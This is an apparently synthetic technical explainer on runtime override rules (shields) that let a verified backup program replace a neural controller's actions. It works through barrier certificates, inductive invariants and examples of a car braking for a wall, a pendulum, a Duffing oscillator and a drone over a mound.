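# Runtime override rules for shielding neural policies with verified programs

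## A neural policy, a verified program and the choice between them

A runtime override rule is a test that a control computer applies to the output of a neural network controlling a physical system, such as a car, a drone or an artificial pancreas. The network, called the neural policy, has learned its task by trial and error, usually in simulation. It usually performs the task well, but nobody has proved anything about its behaviour. The same computer holds a backup program, a short program that performs the task less well but has a proof of safety. At every control step, the rule determines which of the two acts. A step in which the program's action replaces the network's is called an override. Engineers call the whole arrangement a shield, a safety filter or runtime assurance, depending on their field.

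### One control step

A digital controller chooses an action at fixed intervals, called control periods, and holds that action constant until the period ends. At the start of each period, it measures the state, the list of numbers that describes the system (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity). The neural policy uses the state to propose an action, and the shield then applies the override rule to the state and the proposed action together. The motors or brakes carry out the proposed action if it passes the test, or the backup program's action if it fails.

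The override rule does not depend on the network's internals. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield as a function from a state and a desired action to an actual action. Its safety argument holds whatever controller proposed the desired action, so engineers can retrain the network, or swap it for a much larger one, without redoing the proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relies on the same separation. Its proof depends only on the backup controller and an analysis of the uncertainty in the dynamics model, and is easier when the backup comes from a restricted class such as linear controllers.

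### What the proof covers

A safety proof starts from a set of unsafe states, which the system must never enter. In the running example from *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019), a motor balances a pendulum that starts within 20° of upright, and any lean of 90° or more is unsafe. The proof must show that the backup program never lets the pendulum lean that far. Simulation cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many starting states and the program may run forever.

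The way round is an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. If the system is in the set and the backup program acts for one control period, the system is still in the set afterwards.

The third condition concerns a single step, but it applies again after every step, so a system that starts in the set and follows the program never leaves it.

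To find such a set, Zhu and colleagues search for a polynomial E that is positive on all unsafe states, is at most zero on all starting states, and never rises from one step to the next while the program acts. These conditions make E a barrier certificate, which proves that the system never crosses from the safe side, where E is at most zero, to the unsafe side, where E is positive. For invariance, it would be enough that E never climbs above zero, but the stricter condition that E never rises keeps the search convex, and standard solvers handle convex problems well. It is convenient to work with the margin h = −E, which is at least 0 exactly inside the invariant.

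All this works for the backup program because the program is small. One that Zhu and colleagues found for the pendulum multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular velocity by −5.87, then adds the results. Substituting this formula into polynomial equations of motion gives another polynomial, so the three conditions become inequalities that a solver can check. One of their pendulum networks, by contrast, has two hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons. To follow such a network, a verifier has to push whole sets of states through every neuron and then through the physics at each step, and it slightly overestimates the set each time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, gives this compounding error as the reason such verifiers stop at a finite number of steps.

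Verifiers have improved, but not enough to make shields unnecessary. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six verifiers on twelve standard problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. At ten decisions a second, 50 steps is five seconds of operation. Their own verifier did best, certifying six of the eight problems whose specifications hold. None of the six could certify the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables.

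Some networks can still be proved safe for unlimited time. *Vancomycert* describes a method named VerSAILLE, which starts from a set of permitted actions already proved safe forever and derives from it a condition on the network alone. Any network that meets this condition everywhere inherits the guarantee, as the method's developers demonstrated on airborne collision avoidance. A shield, by contrast, works without the network having to meet any such condition.

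Proving the backup program safe does not prove the network safe, even if the program imitates the network, because the third condition covers only the program's actions. A different action in the same state leads to a different next state, which the proof does not cover. This gap showed up when Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limit to 30° and simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The network on its own entered the unsafe region 41 times. With the shield it never did, and the shield overrode only 414 of the five million decisions. The network can rely on a weaker fact, that the backup program can take over from any state inside the invariant and keep the system safe. The main job of an override rule is therefore to make sure that the system is always inside the invariant when the next decision comes.

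### Safe now, but past saving

Refusing any action whose next state is unsafe is not enough, because physical systems have inertia. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has hit nothing, so its state is literally safe, but no driver can prevent the crash. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) make the same point about repairing networks after a failed verification, where the action that caused the violation may have come many steps earlier, when nothing looked wrong.

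A recoverable state is one from which the backup program can keep the system safe indefinitely. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) distinguish recoverable states from merely admissible ones, which violate no safety constraint at present. Recoverability depends on the backup program, so one that brakes at half strength may have fewer recoverable states than one that brakes fully. Kresse and colleagues use a different notion, the losing set, which contains the states from which no controller can avoid eventually reaching an unsafe state. A state can be neither recoverable nor losing if this backup program cannot keep the system safe from that state onward but a better one could.

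Every state in the invariant is recoverable, and every recoverable state is currently safe, but neither statement holds in reverse. Ideally the invariant would contain all the recoverable states, but for most systems nobody can work out that set. Computing losing sets exactly is often intractable, and for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Engineers settle for an invariant that a solver can find. For the original pendulum, with its 90° limit, the invariant is substantially smaller than the region the safety condition permits. Some of the states left out are probably harmless but lack a proof, and a rule that relies only on the invariant will treat them as dangerous.

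### From Simplex to distilled programs

The arrangement predates its use with neural networks. It comes from the Simplex architecture, which Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s so that factory and defence software could be upgraded without a shutdown. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production. The usual protection, several identical computers that vote, did not help, because an upgrade to a minority of them is outvoted, while a bug in an upgrade to the majority brings the system down.

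Simplex let the controllers differ. The new software ran the plant while a trusted safety controller stood by, and Simplex monitored the plant's behaviour instead of comparing the controllers' outputs. Sha and colleagues divided the plant's states into operational states, mishaps, and hazardous states in between, and defined the safety margin as the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap. They demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to add their own bugs to the control software.

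Later work settled on names for the three parts. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls the unverified, high-performance part the advanced controller, the verified part the baseline controller, and the part that chooses between them the decision module. In the classical version, the baseline controller stayed in charge once it had taken over. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts the list, and a slow verified program takes over if the result fails a check or time runs out. A control command is harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha therefore allows any command, right or not, that keeps the resulting state within the range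 that the simple controller can stabilise. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the stability envelope of a secondary controller derived from the older 747.

The unverified part can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness while turning in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft went into a dive, and a collision avoidance system built on this principle rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

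In 2019, Zhu and colleagues added a way to get the backup program from the neural policy itself. Their method runs a candidate program in simulation, compares its actions with the network's in the states it visits, and adjusts the program's coefficients to shrink the difference, with a heavy penalty for unsafe states. A solver then looks for an invariant. If it finds none, the method tries again with a smaller region of starting states, and it joins the resulting programs with if-conditions until they cover the whole original region. A pendulum forbidden to lean more than 23° needed three programs. Imitating the network is meant to make the program seldom contradict it. The override test checks the predicted next state against the invariant. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still uses this scheme, with a simple linear feedback law with limits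 on its output as the backup and a small verified network as the certificate that marks out the invariant.

### What a rule has to balance

A good override rule is permissive as well as safe, meaning that it refuses few harmless actions. Always overriding would be safest, but it would lose the performance that justifies using a network. In a self-driving task that Zhu and colleagues tested, the shielded network took about 146 steps on average to bring the car to a steady course, while the backup program alone took about 514.

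The check must also finish within the control period, a hundredth of a second in those simulations, and a small aircraft's onboard computer may have limited power. There is a trade-off between speed and permissiveness. When Zhu and colleagues described the invariant for the self-driving task with polynomials of degree 8 instead of degree 4, overrides fell by about 4 per cent, from 128,851 to 123,671, but the extra running time due to the shield rose from 7 to 27 per cent. That looks like a poor trade, though it might be worthwhile on a system where avoiding each override matters more.

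### A car approaching a wall

A car approaching a wall is a simple enough example to work through these trade-offs by hand. The car is d metres from the wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 5 m/s², it never reverses, and the control period is 0.1 s. A state is unsafe if d is negative, so a car that stops just touching the wall counts as safe. The neural policy may propose any acceleration within the limits. The backup program brakes fully until the car stops, then holds it there.

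From speed v, full braking takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop the car. The margin is

h = d − v²/10,

the distance that would be left between bumper and wall if the car braked fully from now on. Suppose it does so for t seconds and has not yet stopped. Its speed is then v − 5t and its distance from the wall is d − vt + 2.5t², so the new margin is

d − vt + 2.5t² − (v − 5t)²/10
= d − vt + 2.5t² − v²/10 + vt − 2.5t²
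= d − v²/10.

Full braking leaves h exactly as it was. Once the car has stopped, h equals d and neither changes.

The states with h ≥ 0 form an inductive invariant. If the car always starts at least 20 m from the wall at no more than 10 m/s, h is at least 10 at the start, so every starting state is in the set. The set contains no unsafe state, because h is negative wherever d is negative. The car never leaves the set under the backup program, because the program never changes h. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a vehicle whose maximum braking is 1 unit, and the rover of Phan and colleagues has the same braking distance, v²/(2a), where a is the maximum deceleration.

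At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, the car needs 10 m to stop, so h = 2. At 20 m/s and 30 m away, it needs 40 m, so h = −10. The car has not hit the wall yet, but even if it brakes fully, it will do so two seconds later at 10 m/s.

Other actions reduce the margin. Under an acceleration a, with braking counted as negative, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/5) metres per second. At 10 m/s, one control period of coasting uses 1 m of margin, and one of full acceleration uses about 1.4 m. Since a is never below −5, the rate is never positive while the car is moving towards the wall, so no action can regain lost margin. At h = 0, full braking is the only acceptable action for a moving car, and below 0 there is none. So in this example, unlike the pendulum, the invariant contains every recoverable state, and no better backup program could enlarge it. Any needless override of this car's network is therefore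 due to an overly conservative rule.

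## The one-step rule: accept an action if the predicted next state stays in the invariant

The simplest override rule built on an invariant predicts where the network's action would take the system after one control period and accepts the action if the predicted state is still in the invariant. Zhu and colleagues give this rule as Algorithm 3 of their 2019 paper, and it remains a standard form. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a 2026 survey, notes that in discrete time a barrier condition directly yields a filter of this kind. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) start from the same rule and ask how well a robot that sees its surroundings only through a camera can approximate it.

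### The algorithm line by line

The shield needs the current state s, the neural policy, the backup program, the invariant and a model of the system's motion. Write f(s, a) for the state that the model predicts one control period after s if action a acts throughout. The algorithm then has three lines:

1. Compute the network's action a in state s, and predict s′ = f(s, a).
2. If s′ is in the invariant, return a.
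3. Otherwise, return the backup program's action in s.

In line 1, Zhu and colleagues predict the next state s′ with Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the period and adds the result to the current state. In line 2, the shield evaluates the polynomial E at s′ and accepts the action if E(s′) ≤ 0 or, equivalently, if the margin h(s′) ≥ 0. Line 3 needs no prediction because the proof already covers what the backup program does from any state in the invariant.

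*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete shield of this type for a quadcopter in half a dozen lines of code. The state consists of an angle η and an angular velocity ω, E is a degree-4 polynomial in the two, and the backup action is −0.12η − 0.97ω. If the predicted state has η = 1 and ω = 0, E is −2.38 and the shield accepts the network's action. If the angle is the same but ω = 0.5, E is +0.75 and the backup program acts instead.

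That code stores the predicted state in η and ω, which previously held the current state, so a literal copy would compute the backup action from the predicted state. The algorithm uses the current state instead, and the proof covers only the backup action computed that way.

When Zhu and colleagues search for E, they require that it never rises while the program acts. Line 2 deliberately omits this requirement for the network, which may use up margin as long as some is left at the end of the period. The stricter test would be useless for the car from the previous section. Every action except full braking reduces a moving car's margin, so a shield that refused any loss of margin would brake the car to a halt wherever it was.

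### The car's first refusal

Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the network proposes full acceleration, 2 m/s². As before, the margin is 2 m. Over the control period of 0.1 s, the car would cover 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s. The predicted state is therefore d = 10.99 and v = 10.2, and its margin is

10.99 − 10.2²/10 = 10.99 − 10.404 = 0.586.

This is not negative, so the shield accepts the action.

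At the next decision, the network proposes full acceleration again. The car would travel another 1.03 m and reach 10.4 m/s, leaving a margin of 9.96 − 10.816 = −0.856 m. Accelerating would reduce the margin by 1.442 m, but the car has 0.586 m left, so the shield rejects the action and the car brakes fully. A tenth of a second later, the car is at d = 9.995 and v = 9.7, and its margin is 9.995 − 9.409 = 0.586 m, the same as before braking.

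A general formula saves repeating this calculation. Under an acceleration a held for t seconds, the car travels vt + ½at² metres and its speed becomes v + at. The loss of margin is the distance travelled plus the growth in stopping distance:

vt + ½at² + [(v + at)² − v²]/10
= vt + ½at² + (2vat + a²t²)/10
= (1 + a/5)(vt + ½at²).

So the cost of an action is the distance the car covers during the period, multiplied by 1 + a/5. (The formula assumes that the car doesn't stop partway through.) Full braking makes the factor zero. Coasting makes it 1, so the car pays for each metre it covers with a metre of margin. Full acceleration makes it 1.4, and with t = 0.1 the cost is

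1.4 × (0.1v + 0.01) = 0.14v + 0.014.

The shield accepts full acceleration exactly when h is at least 0.14v + 0.014, which is 1.414 at 10 m/s and 1.442 at 10.2 m/s.

If the network keeps proposing full acceleration, a margin of 0.586 m will cover it only once the speed is below about 4.09 m/s. Each override lowers the speed by 0.5 m/s, so the shield rejects 13 proposals in a row, until the car has slowed to 3.7 m/s. A more moderate network could have kept control, because braking at 2.1 m/s² from 10.2 m/s uses 0.58 × 1.0095, or just under 0.586 m, and would have passed.

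### Why the system stays safe

We prove by induction on the decisions that the system is in the invariant at every decision. This is true at the first decision because the invariant contains every starting state. Suppose it is true at some decision, with the system in state s. There are two cases.

- The shield accepts the network's action a. Then f(s, a) has just passed the test, so it is in the invariant. If the model is right, f(s, a) is where the system will be at the next decision.
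- The shield overrides. The backup program then acts for one period from s, which is in the invariant, so by the third condition in the definition of an inductive invariant the system is still there afterwards.

Either way, the claim is true at the next decision, and so at every decision after that. The invariant contains no unsafe state, so the system is safe at all of them.

In this argument, the network only supplies the action a. The rule can accept a from any state s, because the test checks only whether the predicted next state is in the invariant. When the rule overrides a, the backup program is guaranteed to keep the system in the invariant only if s is already in it. If a gust of wind pushed the system outside the invariant, the backup program would still act whenever the test failed, but without that guarantee.

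Anderson (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, gives the same two-case argument for a model that predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. The shield then accepts an action only if the whole set lies in the invariant. Anderson also requires that any test the shield uses accept an action only if taking it and then following the backup program from then on is safe. The one-step rule meets this requirement because every state in the invariant is recoverable.

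The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the rule can also protect a system while the network is still learning, when its actions are at their worst. Anderson tested this on ten simulated control tasks with a method called Revel, which replaced the shield with an improved one five times during training. Revel was compared with two established learning algorithms: DDPG, which has no safety mechanism, and CPO, which aims to explore safely but offers no guarantee. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety condition in eight of the ten tasks, and CPO averaged 9,906 violations per training run on a pendulum. Revel had no violations on any task. However, constructing new shields took up 87 per cent of the total computing time on average, and the proofs covered only a fixed number of steps.

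### What the proof assumes

The induction has four assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

The system must start in the invariant. If someone switches the shield on when the car is at 30 m and 20 m/s, for example, full braking can't prevent a crash.

The model must be exact, or the system may end up somewhere other than f(s, a). For the car at 12 m and 10 m/s, Euler's method leaves out the extra centimetre the car covers by speeding up, so it predicts a margin of 0.596 instead of 0.586. An error that small matters only near the edge of the invariant, but a network optimized for performance may keep the system there much of the time. The next section deals with such errors.

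The shield must decide instantly, because it predicts from the state it measured, and the prediction is wrong if the system has moved on by the time the action starts. Suppose the computer takes 0.05 s to approve the car's acceleration at 12 m and 10 m/s, and the car is meanwhile accelerating under the previous command. By the end of the approved action, the car will have accelerated for 0.15 s. This reduces the margin by 1.4 × (1.5 + 0.0225) = 2.13 m, more than the 2 m available. The car therefore leaves the invariant, even though the shield's check was correct for the state it measured. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned models that control machines, lists fresh state estimates, met deadlines and correct computation among the conditions for a safety filter to work.

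Finally, the invariant must be proved for the control period that the computer actually uses. This is easy to overlook because the program and the polynomial look the same whatever the period. Suppose a system's state is a single number x, its rate of change is the action, and the backup program returns −15x. With a period of 0.1 s, each step changes x by −1.5x, to −0.5x. The system overshoots zero but ends up closer to it, so the set of states with x between −1 and 1 is invariant. With a period of 0.2 s, each step changes x by −3x, to −2x, so a system that starts at x = 0.6 leaves the set in one step, at −1.2. An engineer who slowed down the control loop to save computing power would therefore have to redo the proof. The car is an exception, because full braking leaves its margin unchanged over any length of time.

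### Why the current state is the wrong one to test

A shield could instead test the current state, letting the network act while the system is in the invariant and switching to the backup program when it leaves. This rule may seem simpler because it needs no prediction and doesn't require the shield to examine the proposed action.

But it is unsound. When the car is 11 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, its margin is 1 m, so it is in the invariant and the network may act. The network accelerates fully. At the next decision, the car is 9.99 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s and needs 10.404 m to stop. The test now fails and the backup program brakes fully, but this only keeps the margin at −0.414 m, and the car hits the wall at about 2 m/s.

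The test of the current state failed one step too late, but such a test becomes sound if it leaves enough margin for the worst action the network could take in one period. The worst-case margins in the next section use this idea.

A related mistake is to leave something out of the state. A shield that knows only the car's position can't tell a parked car from a speeding one. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) use a grid of positions and make up for the missing speed by remembering earlier positions. To enforce a speed limit, a shield has to remember one position, which it compares with the proposed next position. An acceleration limit requires two remembered positions, and a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, requires three. Cano and colleagues prove that less memory is not enough in general.

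Their work also shows what the one-step rule can achieve with the best possible set rather than one that is merely provable. Because the grid is finite, an algorithm can mark every history in which each available action might break a limit, then repeatedly mark any history from which no action reliably avoids the marked ones. Once no more can be marked, the unmarked histories are exactly those from which some controller can stay safe forever. A one-step rule that keeps the system among them refuses an action only if accepting it would make safety impossible to guarantee. This exhaustive marking is not available for systems with continuous states, and a shield based on a polynomial invariant usually refuses more actions.

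### Programs with several branches

Some tasks, such as the pendulum with the 23° limit, need a backup program made of several formulas joined by if-conditions. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With x for the displacement, y for the velocity and a for the force that the controller applies, x changes at the rate y, and y changes at the rate

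−0.6y − x − x³ + a.

The system starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and it is unsafe if either of them leaves the range from −5 to 5. The backup program is:

- if E₁(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.39x − 1.41y;
- otherwise, if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.88x − 2.34y;
- otherwise, abort.

E₁ and E₂ are polynomials of degree 4, each proved for the formula that follows it. The method found 0.39x − 1.41y first, but its invariant left out some starting states, including one at x ≈ 2.2 and y = 2, where the weight is far from the centre and moving outwards. The method then searched for another formula that works there. In that state, the original formula gives a force of −1.96 and the added one gives −2.74, which pushes back about 40 per cent harder. The union of the two invariants contains all the starting states, though neither invariant does alone.

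The union is an inductive invariant for the whole program. From any state in the union, the program uses a formula whose own invariant contains that state, so one period later the system is still in that invariant and hence in the union. The program may pick the other formula at the next decision, because the two regions overlap and the conditions are checked in a fixed order. The system still stays in the union, because the same argument applies to whichever formula the program picks. A system that starts in the union never reaches the abort line, which is included for completeness.

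The shield therefore tests the predicted state against the union and accepts the action if E₁(s′) ≤ 0 or E₂(s′) ≤ 0. The margin h is the larger of −E₁ and −E₂. If the test fails, the shield uses the branch that is valid in the current state.

The shield accepts s′ in either region because requiring it to be in the same region as s would still be safe, but would needlessly stop the network from moving between regions. The shield chooses the override branch by s because an override happens only when s′ is outside both regions, so a program that looked up its branch by s′ would find none and abort.

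Anderson's programs also have branches, each of which applies one formula in a region bounded by planes. The method splits regions further so that the program can imitate the network more closely. These regions are not invariants, because the system may cross from one to another under the program's control. Anderson therefore computes an invariant for the whole program, and the shield checks the predicted states against it.

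### The pendulum tests

Zhu and colleagues also tested a pendulum with a 23° limit, in addition to the one with a 30° limit, again in 1,000 simulated runs and five million decisions. Shi and colleagues later used the same method to synthesise shields and tested them at the same scale, with limits of 30° on the angle and 30° per second on the angular velocity.

| Test | Unsafe runs, network alone | Unsafe runs, shielded | Overrides |
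|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 30° limit (Zhu and colleagues) | 41 | 0 | 414 |
| Pendulum, 23° limit (Zhu and colleagues) | 60 | 0 | 65 |
| Pendulum, 30° limit, 1 m long (Shi and colleagues) | 41 | 0 | 50 |
| Pendulum, 30° limit, 1.5 m long (Shi and colleagues) | 166 | 0 | 211 |
| Quadcopter (Shi and colleagues) | 182 | 0 | 296 |

Overrides were rare. Zhu and colleagues' shield replaced about one action in 12,000 with the 30° limit and about one in 77,000 with the 23° limit. If the shielded runs started from the same states as the unshielded ones, the 23° result is close to the minimum number of overrides needed. Each of the 60 unsafe runs needed at least one override to turn out differently, so at most five overrides could have been unnecessary.

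The 30° result is harder to interpret, because it amounts to about ten overrides for every run that would have gone wrong. The extra overrides were not necessarily needless, since a network heading for the limit may need correcting several times in a row, as the car's network did. Shi and colleagues also point out that every override puts the system on a new path, where it may meet dangers it would not have met under the network alone. Their own test of a 30° pendulum had the same 41 unsafe runs but only 50 overrides. The synthesis method involves random search, so it may have found a different program with a larger invariant. It would be unwise to treat either figure as typical of the rule.

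The zeros in the table match the proof's prediction, but on their own they would be weak evidence. A system that fails in 3 of every 1,000 runs on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. Simulation can catch implementation mistakes, such as a bug in the shield's code, a rounding error in the solver that found the polynomial, or a backup action computed from the wrong state.

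The proof would hold even for a shield that overrode the network at every step, so only running the network can show how often it needs the shield, how often the shield steps in, and how much performance is lost as a result. In Shi and colleagues' eight simulated systems, the unshielded networks failed in 7.9 per cent of runs on average.

Neither the proof nor these simulations can show that the model matches a real machine. The simulated pendulum moves according to known equations, and the shield predicts its motion with the same equations or a close approximation. If the friction in a real pendulum's bearing differed from the value in the model, the proof and all five million simulated decisions would be about a slightly different pendulum.

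## Allowing for model error and for what happens between decisions

The one-step rule predicts a single next state and relies on the system arriving exactly there. Real systems usually arrive somewhere nearby, and the rule doesn't check the states they pass through on the way. A shield can handle both problems by checking every state the system might reach up to the next decision.

### What a single predicted state leaves out

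Some of the error comes from the arithmetic. As the previous section showed, Euler's method leaves out the extra centimetre that the car covers by speeding up. If the car has a margin of 1.41 m at 10 m/s, a period of full acceleration uses slightly more than that, but the shield accepts it. The car ends the period 4 mm short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the wall at 0.2 m/s despite full braking. The damage would be slight, but the error in the distance grows with the square of the control period, so a period of 0.5 s would increase it from 1 cm to 25 cm.

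Sensors also add errors. Suppose the distance reading can be wrong by 0.1 m and the speed reading by 0.1 m/s. The shield reads 11.5 m and 10 m/s, calculates a margin of 1.5 m and accepts full acceleration. If the car is really at 11.4 m and 10.1 m/s, its margin is only 1.199 m and full acceleration uses up 1.428 m, so the car eventually hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s.

The model also leaves out disturbances, which are forces such as wind. For example, a 5 per cent downhill gradient reduces the car's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and a flat-road model omits this effect.

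A system can also be in danger between two decisions even if it is safe at both. This cannot happen to the car, because it never reverses and no action increases its margin, so its margin is lowest at the end of the period. But a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 2 m in 0.1 s. It could be in front of a post at one decision, and its predicted state at the next could be behind the post. The predicted state passes the test because the equations of motion do not include the collision.

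### The rule for a whole control period

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that covers all these cases. The shield must override if any state reachable during the period is unsafe, or if any state reachable at the end of the period is unrecoverable.

The requirement is stricter at the end of the period because the backup program can take over only at a decision. Between decisions the action is fixed, so the system only has to be safe. It may even pass through states from which the backup program could not keep it safe, as long as the network's action takes it out of them before the period ends.

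The proof is the same induction as before, with "recoverable" in place of "in the invariant". The override case still holds because if a backup program can keep the system safe forever from one state, it can also do so from the state the system reaches one period later. A rule that overrides more often is also sound, so engineers can replace the exact set of reachable states with a larger set that is easier to compute.

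To account for all the uncertainty, the reachable set must include the outcome for every disturbance the designers allow for and every current state that fits the sensor readings. A Simplex design from 2017 computed such a set at every decision and checked that a barrier certificate was positive throughout it. Damare and colleagues wanted a faster check, since computing reachable sets takes far longer than evaluating a polynomial.

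The version that needs the least computation ignores the proposed action and assumes the worst one. For the car at 10 m/s, the worst action reduces the margin by 1.414 m, so the network may do anything while the margin is at least that large. Testing only the current state is sound when done this way, but it rules out some safe actions. At a margin of 1.2 m, it would rule out coasting, which reduces the margin by only 1 m.

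### The car with worn brakes

Suppose the car's brakes are worn and full braking gives between 4.5 and 5 m/s². At 10 m/s the car may need 100/9 = 11.1 m to stop instead of 10 m. A shield that still used the margin d − v²/10 could let the car get as close as 10 m to the wall at that speed. If full braking then gave only 4.5 m/s², the car would hit the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

The remedy is to compute the margin for the weakest possible brakes:

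h = d − v²/9.

If full braking really gives b m/s², this margin changes at the rate v(b/4.5 − 1), which is never negative for b between 4.5 and 5. The states with h ≥ 0 are therefore an inductive invariant for every b in that range.

An acceleration a held for t seconds now reduces the margin by (1 + a/4.5)(vt + ½at²). In the previous section, the car at 12 m and 10 m/s had a margin of 2 m, and the shield allowed full acceleration. Now the margin is 12 − 11.111 = 0.889 m and full acceleration would use 1.459 m, so the shield blocks it. It would also block coasting. To keep control, the network would have to brake at about 0.5 m/s² or more, assuming the brakes deliver gentle braking accurately.

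After the refusal, the car brakes fully for one period. The margin stays at 0.889 m if the brakes give 4.5 m/s² and rises to 0.997 m if they give 5 m/s². If the braking rate were known exactly, no action could regain lost margin, but here the car regains some whenever the brakes outperform the worst case. The worst-case assumption still reserves v²/90 metres of road that a car braking at 5 m/s² doesn't need, which is 1.1 m at 10 m/s and 4.4 m at 20 m/s.

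An error in the network's own action matters much less. If the brakes were perfect but the engine could deliver 2.2 m/s² when the network commanded 2, full acceleration at 10 m/s would use up 1.456 m of the safety margin instead of 1.414 m, a difference of about 4 cm. The engine error acts for only one period before the shield measures the state again, whereas the braking error builds up over the whole stop. The invariant itself therefore has to hold for every possible outcome of the backup program's actions, and adding a little slack to the one-step prediction is not enough.

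### A switching condition from a barrier certificate

The design by Damare and colleagues avoids computing reachable sets by predicting the margin h directly. Their h is a barrier certificate, negative on the unsafe states and at least 0 elsewhere. While the backup program acts, it must satisfy

ḣ + σ(h) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The margin may therefore fall while it is positive, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. This is a looser condition than the one Zhu and colleagues use, under which the margin may never fall at all.

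To derive the override test, let η be the control period and h⁽ⁱ⁾ the i-th time derivative of h in state s while action a acts. The Taylor prediction of the margin δ seconds ahead is

ĥ(s, a, δ) = h(s) + h⁽¹⁾δ + h⁽²⁾δ²/2! + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾δⁿ/n!

The prediction stops at degree n, so it has an error. By Taylor's theorem, the error at the end of the period equals the next term of the series, with the derivative taken at some unknown moment along the way. Its size is therefore at most

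λ(a) = the largest value of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)! over all admissible states,

where the admissible states form a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.

This bound holds only if the system stays in the box for the whole period. Damare and colleagues therefore find the fastest rate at which each variable can fall or rise anywhere in the box under action a, multiply it by η, and move the box's limits inwards by that amount. A system that starts in the smaller box cannot leave the larger one within one period, because some variable would have to change faster than it can.

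The shield overrides the neural policy if ĥ(s, a, η) − λ(a) ≤ 0, or if s is outside the smaller box. Engineers derive the expressions for h, λ and the limits in advance, so the control computer only has to evaluate them.

With the original brakes, the car's margin has the derivatives ḣ = −v(1 + a/5) and ḧ = −a(1 + a/5), and all higher derivatives are zero. For full acceleration and n = 1, the prediction is ĥ = h − 0.14v and the error bound is λ = 2.8 × 0.1²/2 = 0.014. The shield overrides when h ≤ 0.14v + 0.014, which matches the exact threshold except in the case of equality. For braking at 2 m/s², the test is slightly too strict because the neglected term would add 6 mm of margin, but the test subtracts 6 mm, overstating the loss by 1.2 cm. Choosing n = 2 makes the prediction exact for every action.

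The box can cause more trouble than the Taylor error. Suppose the admissible distances run from 0 to 100 m and the admissible speeds go up to 30 m/s. The fastest car covers 3 m in a period, so the smaller box starts 3 m from the wall. The shield would then override the network at any distance below 3 m, even for a car moving at walking pace. The box is needed only to make the error bound valid, and h is already used to keep the car from hitting the wall, so an engineer could set the box's lower distance limit to −3 m instead.

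### A dip that the end-of-period test misses

Damare and colleagues try to prove that their condition satisfies the general rule, including its requirement that no state during the period is unsafe. In their 2022 proof, they correctly note that λ(a) bounds the prediction error at every moment of the period. They then use ĥ(s, a, η) − λ(a), a value for the end of the period, as a lower bound on h throughout. That doesn't follow, because λ(a) limits the gap between the true and predicted margins at the same moment, and the margin itself may change a good deal during the period.

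A drone flying over a mound is a counterexample. Let x be its horizontal position and y its height in metres. The action sets its velocity directly. The ground has the profile y = 1 − x², so the mound is 1 m high and the margin is h = y + x² − 1. The backup program flies the drone straight up at 1 m/s and levels off at 2 m. This never reduces h, and it raises h at 1 m/s everywhere inside the mound, so h meets the conditions for a barrier certificate.

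Now the drone is at x = −1 and y = 0.5, where h = 0.5, and the network proposes flying horizontally at 20 m/s for 0.1 s. After δ seconds the margin is

h = 0.5 − 40δ + 400δ².

At the end of the period the margin is 0.5 − 4 + 4 = 0.5. With n = 2 the prediction is exact and λ is zero, so the shield accepts the action if the box is a few metres wide in each direction. But halfway through the period the margin is 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5, so the drone is half a metre inside the mound.

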